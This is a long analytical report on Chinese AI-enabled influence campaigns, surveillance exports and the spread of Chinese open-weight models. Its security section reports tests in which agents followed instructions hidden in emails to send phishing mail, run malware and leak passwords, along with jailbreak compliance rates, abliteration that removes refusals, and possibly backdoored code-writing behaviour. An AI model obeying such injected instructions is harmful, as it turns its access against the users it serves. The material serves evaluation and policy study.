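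Who posts a message seems to matter more than whether AI wrote it. OpenAI found good evidence of this in a Russian operation, whose operator used one prompt to generate seven posts for X. Investigators found six of them, each on a different account. The most successful had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least successful had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Gaining followers is still expensive, even though language models can write posts almost for free.

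China can avoid this problem by amplifying real people who already have followers. Reuters and the Taiwanese research group IORG found that Chinese state media increasingly promote Taiwanese critics of the DPP, including influencers and opposition politicians. These critics presumably believe what they say. Spreading their words requires no fake accounts and very little AI, and platforms have no obvious reason to stop it.

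Experiments show that AI can be very persuasive under the right conditions. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), a study from Britain's AI Security Institute and Oxford University, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

Covert AI persuasion had much less effect than open persuasion in an experiment with 3,160 people, which Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla describe in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). A chatbot secretly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved their opinions by the equivalent of one percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them moved opinions by 21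 points.

Neither experiment tested social media posts, but together they suggest that short posts by strangers are a weak way to persuade. In an open conversation, the AI has the person's attention, can ask what they think and can answer their objections. People spend only a few seconds on a comment from an unknown account and can't get an answer to their doubts from it. Even the hidden chatbot had advantages over such a comment, since people had chosen to use it and kept coming back.

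Small effects could still decide a very close race. Suppose a campaign reached a tenth of a city's voters and persuaded one in 100 of those to switch from one candidate to the other. That is one voter in 1,000, which would change the gap between the candidates by 0.2 percentage points. The gap in Taipei was much larger, at about eight points.

There are two reasons to be careful with this conclusion. First, a false story about a candidate may spread in ways that an argument about economic policy does not, especially if hundreds of accounts make it look widely believed. Second, researchers see only the campaigns that are detected. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy chose well-documented operations, and sloppy campaigns are easier to document than skilful ones, so the typical campaign may be somewhat more skilful than their examples.

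The experiments suggest that private conversation is the more serious danger. An AI persona could befriend a target, talk for weeks and then argue openly for a position. GoLaxy's files describe something close to this, and fake dating profiles would be a natural way to begin. There is no public evidence that Chinese operators have changed political views this way on a large scale. Popular Chinese chatbots with a political slant could also influence opinions, though the eight-week experiment suggests that a slant alone may have little effect.

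### Frightening people and spreading distrust

Some campaigns target one person, so they don't need an audience. The February user's reports describe a long effort to silence Chinese dissidents abroad, and OpenAI found public traces of several cases.

In 2023 the teams spread a false report that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, using a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone. Voice of America's Chinese service reported on the hoax at the time. The teams also claimed to have posted insults against another critic, Hui Bo, drawn him into arguments and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. They said they had created dozens of copies of his account so people searching for him would find the fakes. When OpenAI checked in November 2025, X had restricted Hui's account, and the copies appeared ahead of it in search results. OpenAI could not confirm that the complaints had caused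 the restriction.

AI makes this kind of harassment easier. The user suggested that some of the false complaints to platforms included AI-generated screenshots as evidence. A platform that receives thousands of complaints will probably let software decide many of them, and the software may not recognise a forged screenshot. Models can also write large numbers of insults, although ChatGPT refused when the data-centre group asked it to attack Li Ying, a dissident known online as "Teacher Li".

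The operators combined these methods with older ones. According to the user, plain-clothes officers in China put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, then posted photographs of the posters online as if they were genuine. In the United States, operators reportedly dressed up as immigration officials and warned a dissident that their public statements had broken the law. Someone who knows that the police can reach their family will take an anonymous threat online more seriously.

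The user claimed that some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up. Li and Hui were still active in late 2025, so the pressure does not always work. But views and shares don't measure whether harassment succeeds. If one exile stops speaking, people who relied on that person for news lose a source, and other exiles may also keep quiet.

Campaigns also aim more broadly to create distrust, which is harder to measure. The Global Taiwan Institute, a research organisation in Washington, says Beijing's messages have shifted from praising China to deepening divisions within Taiwan and undermining trust in its government and armed forces. A Taiwanese security official told Reuters that the accounts on Threads "make people turn against each other", grow disgusted with democracy and stay at home on election day. *Inside China’s Cognitive Warfare Playbook Against Taiwan* (2026), from the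 American think tank FPRI, cites Doublethink Lab's finding that the organisations behind such campaigns have stayed the same for six years while their technology has changed.

Experts quoted in *Tackling doubt and distrust* (Chew, 2026) say that disinformation can damage trust in democracy even when it changes no votes. That is plausible, but domestic politics and scandals also reduce trust, and no public study has separated China's effect from theirs. To measure it, researchers would have to survey the same people repeatedly and know which posts each person had seen, and only the platforms have that information.

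Fear of manipulation can cause some of the same harm as Chinese influence campaigns, even when China does nothing. In October a Taiwanese politician hinted that people who supported Puma Shen online were paid propagandists. Once voters know that fake accounts are common, they can dismiss anyone they disagree with as fake. Governments may add to this suspicion when they publish very large counts of hostile posts without saying how many people saw them.

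## What happens when other countries buy Chinese surveillance systems?

Authoritarian governments tend to increase digital repression after they buy Chinese telecommunications equipment, but researchers have found no such effect in democracies. Many buyers already wanted more control over their citizens, and some also use Western surveillance technology. Chinese suppliers can sometimes access the data their systems collect, but there is little public evidence that Beijing exploits this.

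### What Chinese firms sell

The most visible product is the camera network. Hikvision and Dahua make the cameras, and face-recognition software turns each face into a set of numbers and compares them with the numbers from police or identity-card photographs. Huawei and ZTE sell larger "safe city" packages that send the video to a police command centre. Nyabiage's *Chinese surveillance tech rolled out in Africa* reports that China often provides African buyers with credit along with the equipment, and that Nigeria is the largest market on the continent.

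Police data platforms combine records that different agencies used to keep separately. ZTE helped Venezuela build the database behind its "fatherland card", which stores people's party membership, social media use, finances and medical history.

Other equipment monitors and filters internet traffic. Telecoms companies install it where large amounts of traffic pass through, and it uses a technique called deep packet inspection to examine each packet of data. If a connection is encrypted, the equipment can usually identify which site someone visits but not what they read there. It can also detect and block virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to get around censorship. Filtering relies largely on rules that people write, so AI matters more for searching the records the equipment produces.

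### How separate records become one profile

The software builds a profile by matching details that appear in more than one set of records. In countries that require people to register their SIM cards, a phone number is linked to a name and an identity card. The phone company's records show where the phone has been and whom it called, and the internet provider's records show which sites it connected to. Face recognition can add places where the owner was seen without the phone. The software can then map the people the owner calls, meets or shares online groups with.

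The Chinese company Geedge Networks has tested such a system in Xinjiang, the region where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs. Geedge's Cyber Narrator software draws these graphs and looks for unusual gatherings, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025). The software can also send an alert when a chosen person enters an area, changes SIM card, calls abroad or uses a VPN.

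A language model makes such records easier to use. An officer could ask in ordinary words who had met a certain activist twice in the past month, and the model would write the database query and summarise the results. Police used to need trained analysts for this, which limited how many people they could examine closely.

*China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026), by the two Vanderbilt researchers who studied the GoLaxy files, examines leaked minutes and progress reports from Geedge's research teams. According to these documents, the teams were exploring how language models could combine people's movements, social ties and browsing into profiles of "harmful" individuals and predict what they would do next. In 2024, the last year the files cover, the teams complained of a shortage of AI chips and turned to knowledge graphs, an older method that stores fixed links between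 people, places and things.

Benson and Goldstein say it is unclear what the system can do now, and that its predictions may be less accurate than its designers hope. They list four countries that bought Geedge's systems but don't show that any received the predictive software. They argue for stricter US export controls on chips, and the evidence of a chip shortage supports their case.

When surveillance software combines records, it also carries over their errors. If a family shares a phone, the software may attribute one person's contacts to another, and a fluent summary can hide how weak the link was. In face recognition, even a low error rate produces many false alarms at scale. A network that scans a million faces a day and wrongly matches one in 10,000 to a wanted person will produce 100 false alarms daily. A government may tolerate such errors if it mainly wants to frighten its critics.

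### What the Geedge files show

Fang Binxing, known as the father of China's internet censorship system, the Great Firewall, founded Geedge in 2018. More than 100,000 of the company's internal documents leaked, and journalists and human rights groups spent almost a year studying them before publishing their findings in September 2025. Technical tests support the files' authenticity. Ablove, Walker and colleagues, in *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak* (2026), built a working copy of the company's main product, the Tiangou Secure Gateway, from the leaked code and found quirks in it that also appear in the Great Firewall.

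InterSecLab, a digital forensics group that studied the files for its report *The Internet Coup*, identified contracts with four foreign governments and a fifth that it could not name:

- Kazakhstan was one of Geedge's first clients and bought the Tiangou gateway, according to The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall’s censorship* (2025).
- In Ethiopia, Geedge started work in about 2021, during the Tigray war. Researchers told Global Voices that the government used the system to detect and respond to unrest.
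- In Pakistan, Geedge took over in 2023 from the Canadian company Sandvine, which had supplied an earlier national firewall.
- In Myanmar, also from 2023, Geedge helped the military junta block 55 apps, including Signal and WhatsApp.

Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Exporting the Great Firewall* reports that operators in Myanmar monitor as many as 81 million connections at once. A single phone can open dozens of connections, so this does not mean they monitor 81 million people.

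The buyers decide what to censor. *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* (Tong and Cai, 2025) describes an interface in which local staff choose which VPNs to block, while the vendor, Geedge, updates the underlying software from China. Geedge also keeps a shared list of the VPN servers its customers find, so a server discovered in one country can soon be blocked in the others.

The files contain little about prices or contract terms and no explicit orders from the Chinese state. Tong and Cai also found no direct evidence that Myanmar's junta had used Geedge's equipment to target particular activists, although the equipment would allow it to do so.

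Geedge, China's foreign ministry and China's internet regulator did not respond to The Globe and Mail. According to the files, Frontiir, an internet provider in Myanmar, had Geedge hardware in its data centres. Frontiir denied helping with censorship or surveillance. Pakistan's government did not answer letters from Amnesty International.

### How many countries buy, and which ones?

Huawei said in its 2018 annual report that its safe city systems served more than 700 cities in over 100 countries. That is a sales claim, and it does not show how many of the systems included face recognition. Independent counts from the time were lower, ranging from 18 countries (Freedom House) to 52 (the Center for Strategic and International Studies), partly because they counted different things.

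The best data on sales come from *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), for which Beraja, Kao and colleagues searched company announcements and news reports and found 1,636 international deals in surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China exported the most, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. China sold to 83 of the 100 largest economies, and the United States sold to 57. The data leave out secret deals and include some harmless ones, such as a German company's security system for a bridge.

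About half of China's deals were with established democracies. But compared with its exports of other advanced technology, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy. American exports did not follow this pattern. Chinese firms still did not dominate sales to these countries. On average, each country made 8.5 deals, of which 2.2 were with Chinese suppliers and 0.8 with American ones.

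The timing of the purchases suggests that governments wanted the technology to help them control unrest. Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to make a deal with a Chinese firm in years when unrest rose sharply (by one standard deviation). They found no such increase in the two years before the unrest, or in deals with American firms. The estimates are close to the usual threshold of statistical significance, so this evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. These governments also bought more Chinese weapons in years of unrest.

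### Does repression rise afterwards?

Beraja and colleagues found that elections became less free and fair in autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. They don't claim that the technology caused this. A ruler who is tightening control may buy cameras and rig elections at the same time, and purchases from the United States were associated with a similar, though less certain, decline. They also report that only one of the 21 heavier buyers later became a full democracy, compared with five of the 23 lighter buyers. That difference could easily be chance because there are so few countries.

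The strongest evidence of an effect comes from a study summarised in *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism*, from Stanford University's centre on democracy and development (CDDRL). The study covers 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries from 2000 to 2017. The researchers compared repression in each country that received a sizeable project with an estimate of how it would have developed without the project, based on countries that did not receive one.

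Digital surveillance, internet shutdowns, website filtering and punishment for online posts all increased after Huawei projects in autocracies, but none increased in democracies. The general growth of digital infrastructure had no such effect, which makes it less likely that repression rose simply because more people were online.

This method accounts for many differences between buyers and other countries, but it can't rule out that a government had already decided on a crackdown and bought equipment to carry it out. The study measures repression using expert ratings, which Huawei's reputation may influence. About 90 per cent of the projects' value was in communications, including ordinary phone networks, so the study can't isolate the effect of face recognition or police software. It also doesn't cover the period since language models became common.

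A related study of Africa, *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, also found more surveillance and targeted repression in autocracies, which received 81 per cent of Huawei's transfers to the continent. In African democracies, human rights abuses may have fallen slightly, though that result was less consistent. Institutions could explain the difference. In Costa Rica, for example, a large Huawei customer, prosecutors raided the president's offices in 2020 over a unit that had collected confidential personal data, and the government closed the unit.

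Gagliardone (2020), in *The Impact of Chinese Tech Provision on Civil Liberties in Africa*, accepts that some governments have abused Chinese systems but argues that other fears rest on untested assumptions. Later research partly supports both the fears and the doubts. The equipment does seem to matter, but mostly where the government already represses people.

### Does crime fall?

Sellers and buyers usually justify these systems as a way to fight crime, but there is little evidence that they reduce it. Huawei claimed that crime fell by 46 per cent in 2015 in the parts of Kenya that its system covered. CSIS pointed out that Kenya's police had recorded a much smaller fall in Nairobi and a rise in Mombasa.

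Surveillance cameras in general can reduce crime a little. A 2019 review by Piza, Welsh and colleagues, covering 40 years of research, found about 13 per cent less crime in places with cameras than in comparable places without them, with the largest reductions in car parks. Most of the studies were from Britain and the United States, where police may be better able to act on what the cameras show, so they are weak evidence about the effect of a Chinese system in Lusaka or Kampala.

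### How different are Western suppliers?

Governments can easily combine suppliers, as Pakistan has done. Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) describes a phone-tapping system that can spy on more than four million people at once, using technology from Utimaco of Germany and Datafusion of the United Arab Emirates. Pakistan also uses Geedge's firewall, which includes hardware or software from Niagara Networks of the United States and Thales of France. An early version of the firewall reused equipment that Sandvine had left behind, according to Amnesty International's *Shadows of control*. Asia News Network's *Pakistani authorities allegedly spying on millions through mass surveillance systems* reports that telecoms companies have used the firewall to block the website of the opposition party PTI.

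Amnesty contacted 20 companies about its findings, but only Niagara and AppLogic Networks (Sandvine's successor) replied, though Utimaco and Datafusion had answered earlier questions. Thales told InterSecLab that its product only manages software licences and has nothing to do with surveillance.

Israeli firms are best known for spyware. NSO Group's Pegasus can take over a phone and read its messages, including encrypted ones that Geedge's gateway normally can't read. But Pegasus is expensive and governments use it on selected people, while a national firewall can monitor everyone's internet traffic. NSO says it sells only to government agencies for fighting crime and terrorism, but investigators have found Pegasus on the phones of journalists and activists.

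Schneier on Security's *Details About Chinese Surveillance and Propaganda Companies* (2025) quotes WIRED magazine's conclusion that the Chinese firm Geedge, like Western surveillance firms, works with universities and adapts its products to what each client wants.

Western companies are easier for their governments and the public to pressure. The United States blacklisted NSO in 2021 and Sandvine in February 2024, and took Sandvine off the list that October after it agreed to leave dozens of countries. But when Sandvine left Pakistan, Geedge replaced it. Restricting one supplier therefore protects people only if no other supplier takes its place.

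### What could Beijing gain?

Sales could give Beijing access to foreign data. InterSecLab found that Geedge's staff managed clients' systems remotely from China and shared data on those countries' internet users with students at MESA Lab, part of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. This is good evidence that foreign data reached a state institution, apparently for research and development. It doesn't show that Chinese spies used the data, and Benson and Goldstein say the files do not reveal any backdoor access. However, Chinese law requires companies to assist the intelligence services.

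The best-known allegation of spying through Chinese equipment came in 2018, when Le Monde reported that computers in the African Union's Chinese-built headquarters had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. China and the African Union's chair both denied it.

Beijing could also benefit if buyers came to depend on Chinese suppliers. Censorship software needs constant updates because VPN makers keep changing their products to avoid detection. Geedge provides these updates and puts time limits on its software licences, so it could stop serving a client that fell out with China. There is no public evidence that Beijing has used this as a threat. Pakistan's switch from Sandvine to Geedge shows that a buyer can change suppliers, although replacing a whole city's cameras, databases and command centre might be harder.

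Finally, sales could spread China's methods of political control, which would make its own system look more normal. Fang has said that Geedge wants to promote "Chinese solutions" abroad. Training and technical help can spread these methods further than equipment alone. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Huawei technicians had helped Ugandan police read the encrypted messages of Bobi Wine, an opposition politician. Huawei denied this, and the newspaper found no evidence that Beijing or Huawei's executives in China had directed the work.

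The research on Huawei suggests that Chinese technology helps authoritarian governments use such methods, but not that it leads democracies to adopt them. Even Geedge's clients hardly needed China to give them the idea. Pakistan had a national firewall five years before Geedge arrived, and Myanmar's junta had been shutting down the internet since its coup in 2021.

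## Does the spread of Chinese open models give Beijing influence?

Chinese open-weight models are now the most downloaded in the world. Their spread gives Beijing some influence over what AI models say about China and helps Chinese diplomats present their country as a generous partner. But it gives Beijing little control over people who run the models on their own machines, because the developer can't switch off a downloaded model.

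### How widely people use them

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. By March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models. Alibaba's Qwen accounted for 942 million of the Chinese downloads, far more than DeepSeek or Kimi.

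Later counts are higher, probably in part because they cover more kinds of models. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), published by CCPIT, a Chinese trade promotion body, puts Qwen's 2026 downloads on Hugging Face at about 2.045 billion by August, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. Alibaba claims more than 3 billion downloads across all platforms, which Fortune (2026) describes as a six-month total and CCPIT describes as cumulative.

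Downloads are a poor measure of use. A program that fetches a model for every test adds a download each time, while a bank that copies a model to its own servers and uses it for years adds only one. Small models also dominate the count. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had about as many downloads as all the models from six other developers combined, including OpenAI and Nvidia.

However, other measures also suggest that Chinese open models are widely used. Developers often fine-tune a model (train it further on their own material) and upload the result. Lambert and Brand found that 70 per cent of new models made this way in February 2026 were based on a Chinese one. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese models' share of the text processed by the leading open models rose from 2.8 to 72.7 per cent in 14 months. That share excludes closed models such as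 GPT and Claude.

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined scientific papers. Of those that relied on a single family of models in 2026, 44 per cent used an open-weight family, and 60.5 per cent of those used a Chinese one. So a little over a quarter of the single-family papers used a Chinese open-weight model.

None of these figures separates foreign users from Chinese ones. China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023, so most of the site's users are probably elsewhere, though Chinese developers can get around the block. In their joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China found that American companies already use Chinese open models widely, but that much of this use is hard to track.

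### Why users want them and why Chinese firms give them away

Price is the most obvious attraction. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, found that Chinese models on OpenRouter cost up to 17 times less than comparable American ones. The saving per completed task can be much smaller, because a cheaper model may need to generate more text or make more attempts. In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's testing body, found that one American model matched the performance of DeepSeek's best model at a 35 per cent lower cost. By the spring of 2026, however, CAISI had found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than a similar American model on five of seven tests.

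Open weights also give users more control. A hospital can fine-tune a model on its own records without sending them to anyone, and users don't have to worry that a foreign government will cut off their access. In June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's two most advanced models to US citizens, and Anthropic suspended access to one of them altogether. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* argues that such restrictions make open models more attractive, and reports that GLM-5.2 had similar abilities to leading American models at as little as a quarter of the cost.

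Chinese companies have commercial reasons to publish their weights. Baidu and Moonshot had kept most of their models closed, but moved towards open release in the months after DeepSeek's success in January 2025. According to Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”*, good benchmark scores were no longer enough by then, and companies increasingly competed to get developers to build on their models. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it can earn money from developers who use Qwen even though the model is free. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires larger companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement before offering K3 commercially.

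The House committees see these releases as "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence", supported by state policy and money. The Chinese government does encourage open models. But the companies would have good reasons to publish their weights anyway, so the releases themselves are weak evidence of a state plan.

### What the models say about Taiwan and Tiananmen

Chinese rules require AI companies to filter political content. A company can do this with a separate program that checks the answers on its own website, but this filter isn't included when someone downloads the weights. It can also train the model itself to avoid certain subjects, and that censorship remains in the downloaded model.

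*R1dacted* (2025) found this kind of built-in censorship in DeepSeek-R1. When researchers asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, the model skipped its usual reasoning and replied that Taiwan had always been "an inalienable part of China's sacred territory". It also refused to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square.

The language of the question makes a large difference to the answer. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, the model's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26 per cent of the Communist Party's talking points, compared with only 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an article by a former State Department official, says that CAISI has found this slant deepening with every new Chinese model, in Chinese, English and other languages, but the Kimi results don't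 fit that claim.

Even the choice of script can change a model's answer. Mainland China writes in Simplified characters and Taiwan in Traditional ones. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) cites a test of ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, in which Kimi K3 passed all ten in Traditional characters but only one in Simplified. Ten questions is a very small sample, but the gap is too large to dismiss. One likely reason is that most of the Simplified text a model learns from was written on the mainland.

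Models from developers outside China also vary like this. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* also cites a study by Ko (2026), in which switching between Chinese and English changed 15 of 17 chat models' answers on whether Taiwan is sovereign. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures in six languages. They found some censorship in all 14 models, mostly directed at each developer's domestic audience. Foreigners who use Chinese models in other languages will therefore usually see milder censorship than people who write in Chinese.

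Censorship can also make a model look cautious. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models help with influence operations, included 50 factual claims critical of China, such as the mass detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Ten of the 19 models treated these claims much like any other political subject. The researchers concluded that political censorship explained part of the apparent caution of models from two Chinese developers.

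Users can remove a model's refusals more easily than its slant. A technique called abliteration suppresses the internal pattern that makes a model refuse. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* found that abliterated models stopped refusing but still gave different answers about Taiwan depending on the script. The slant can also pass to new models. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that R1's censorship carried over to models trained on its outputs. Nvidia, an American company, has trained one of its own models on data generated by Chinese models and tested the result for bias only in English.

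Ordinary fine-tuning, for example on a shop's customer-service records, is unlikely to change what a model says about Taiwan. Retraining aimed at a model's political slant should work better. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) may lead to a more precise method. It locates a "Chinese government alignment" feature inside DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, and uses 30 neutral questions to measure how strongly the feature affects the models' answers.

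The Just Security article warns that Beijing's version of history could become "the global default". The results in English, Spanish and Arabic suggest that this is not happening yet, and the eight-week chatbot experiment suggested that a slant alone may change few opinions. A programmer who uses Qwen to write code may never ask it about Taiwan. Chinese speakers abroad are more exposed, particularly if they also get most of their news from the mainland.

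### How secure are they?

CAISI's September 2025 report on DeepSeek compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. One test measured "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. Agents running on the most secure DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the attacker's instructions as agents running on leading American models. In a simulated office, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. When testers used a common trick for getting round a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, and the American models with 8 per cent.

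The US government presented these results as a victory. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said they showed that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called the report a political attack. He objected that CAISI had left out other open models, such as Meta's Llama and France's Mistral, as well as older American models, so readers couldn't tell whether the weaknesses were specific to Chinese models or common in models with less safety training. He also complained that nobody outside CAISI could repeat its private tests.

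Hartford's complaint about missing comparisons is fair, because testing against four American models can't show that foreign models in general are dangerous. But Hartford makes uncensored models and so has a stake in the argument, and CAISI did include one American open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss. Private tests also have an advantage, since developers can't prepare for them.

Later results suggest that the weaknesses came from how DeepSeek trained its models, and that other Chinese developers can avoid some of them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks it tried worked on the model. GLM-5.2 also resisted attacks that CAISI's software tailored to it for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as closed American models. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests. But, as in the nonprofit SaferAI's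 tests, it never refused a technical task, such as turning a known flaw into a working attack, when testers did not say the purpose was harmful. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting such tasks either.

CAISI tested the American models in that comparison with their companies' extra filters switched on. This is fair to customers comparing products, but it may make the American models themselves look safer than they are. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, whichever country it comes from. CAISI also published good results for GLM-5.2, which makes it a more credible tester than Lutnick's statement might suggest.

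Insecure code may be a more serious problem for businesses. According to the Just Security article, the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned a subject sensitive to the Communist Party. This doesn't show that DeepSeek planted the flaws, which could be an accidental effect of political training. R1 is also now an old model.

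### Who gets the data?

When someone uses DeepSeek's own app, their questions go to servers in China, where the law requires companies to assist the intelligence services. The House Select Committee on the CCP describes this as siphoning data back to China. The risk is real for government secrets or a company's designs, although there is no public evidence of how Chinese agencies have used such data.

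If a company downloads the weights and runs the model on its own machines, the developer in China receives none of its data. Many businesses instead pay an American or European firm to run a Chinese model for them. That firm sees the data, and the customer has to trust its security. The Just Security article warns that the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf have integrated models from Z.ai, so Chinese systems may process American code. Whether any of that code reaches China depends on whose servers run the models, which the article does not say.

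A model can still pose risks when run locally. Hartford suggests monitoring network traffic to check that a local model sends nothing out. This would catch spyware, but not a model trained to write subtly flawed code when a prompt contains a certain phrase. The House committees warn that ordinary tests may miss such behaviour. Hartford points out that CAISI's DeepSeek report contained no evidence of a backdoor.

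The committees' chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid billions of dollars to remove. Models are usually much easier to replace. In August 2024, 44 per cent of new fine-tuned models were based on Meta's Llama. Eighteen months later, developers had moved to Qwen and Llama's share was 11 per cent. They could leave Qwen just as quickly if a better free model appeared, although switching would be harder for a company that has built and tested many products around one model.

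Beijing could still put pressure on users by telling Chinese companies to stop publishing new models. Copies that users already have would keep working but would soon fall behind. There is no public evidence that the Chinese government has threatened this, and the companies would lose foreign business if it did.

### China's offer to developing countries

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become a "monopoly" of a few countries and companies. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, published at the same time, called for shared technical standards, open-source development, data centres, clean power, help for developing countries and a central role for the United Nations. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and offered training, joint research and open models, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation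 Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

The proposal did not win formal approval that year. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, ten African states and 12 Asian states. By November there were 38 founding members. According to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, making China the first member to do so. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) says the organisation is still preparing to become fully operational.

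Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That is useful but modest. If only the other 37 founding members of the governing body shared the places, each would get about 27 a year. Chinese officials have made fewer specific public promises about computing power, which many of these countries need more than they need models.

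Chinese state media present all this as a public good. CGTN (2026) describes the organisation as a response to calls from developing countries to close the digital divide. Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business publication, calls it a sign of Beijing's ambition to lead on global AI standards and infrastructure, and notes that it is outside the UN system. UN Secretary-General António Guterres still attended the signing.

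Both readings can be true, since a free model is just as useful to a Kenyan start-up even if Beijing hopes to gain influence from it. The founding agreement gives China a forum that is based in a Chinese city and has no American member, but the organisation can't set rules for non-members, which include about four-fifths of UN countries. Stronger evidence of rule-setting would be technical standards that favour Chinese suppliers, or the organisation's members beginning to vote with China on AI at the UN.

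### The American alternative

The United States has been trying to sell its AI abroad. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote "full-stack" packages of American chips, data systems, models, security and applications, supported by government loans and guarantees. These packages include advanced chips, which China has few of to spare, but they cost much more than China's free models and need Washington's permission. The June restrictions on Anthropic's models reminded foreign buyers that Washington can withdraw that permission.

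American companies also publish open models, though the House committees concluded that none yet competes with the best Chinese ones on both price and performance. Lambert and Brand found that OpenAI's largest gpt-oss model and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had been downloaded far more than usual for models of their size, so users seem willing to choose American models when good ones are available.

A country can join China's new organisation, run Qwen in its ministries and still buy American hardware, and competition between China and the United States helps it get better terms from both. In November 2025 Kazakhstan, a founding member of the organisation, announced a deal worth about $2 billion for Nvidia's chips.

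## Do limits on chips and model access slow China's military use of AI?

US limits on advanced chips have probably made it harder for Chinese companies to train the most capable models and serve large numbers of users. There is little evidence that they have kept the PLA from using existing models, which take few chips to run. Limits on access to American models probably matter even less, since the PLA can download good Chinese ones.

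### Which tasks need many chips?

AI chips do huge numbers of simple calculations at once, which training and running a language model require. The American company Nvidia makes the most sought-after ones: the A100, the later H100 and H200 (its "Hopper" generation) and the newer Blackwell chips. Analysts often measure computing capacity in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s that could do the same work.

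Training a frontier model takes the most chips. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 2,048 Nvidia chips for about eight weeks. The same run would have taken about 20 years on 16 of those chips. The largest developers now use far more. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* quotes Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo as saying advanced AI systems typically run on networks of 100,000 chips or more. Serving a model to the public also takes many chips, because millions of people may be asking it questions at once.

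A headquarters running a trained model for its own staff needs very few chips. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits in the memory of two H100s. If the parameters are stored less precisely, one H100 is enough. A drone's target-recognition program can run on a small chip inside the aircraft, and the US limits on data-centre chips do not cover chips that weak.

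Some military work needs a moderate amount of computing power, such as simulating weapons, searching a constant stream of satellite images or training an existing model further on military data. AI agents also increase demand for computing power, since one agent may work on a task for hours.

### The US rules since 2022

In October 2022 the US government started requiring licences for sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, and it usually refused them. It also restricted sales of the machines that make such chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China whose slower links between chips kept them just outside the rules. In late 2023 the government closed that gap and also started requiring licences for sales to Chinese-owned companies in other countries. Officials restated the requirement for these companies in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement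 Pause Has Limits* (2026).

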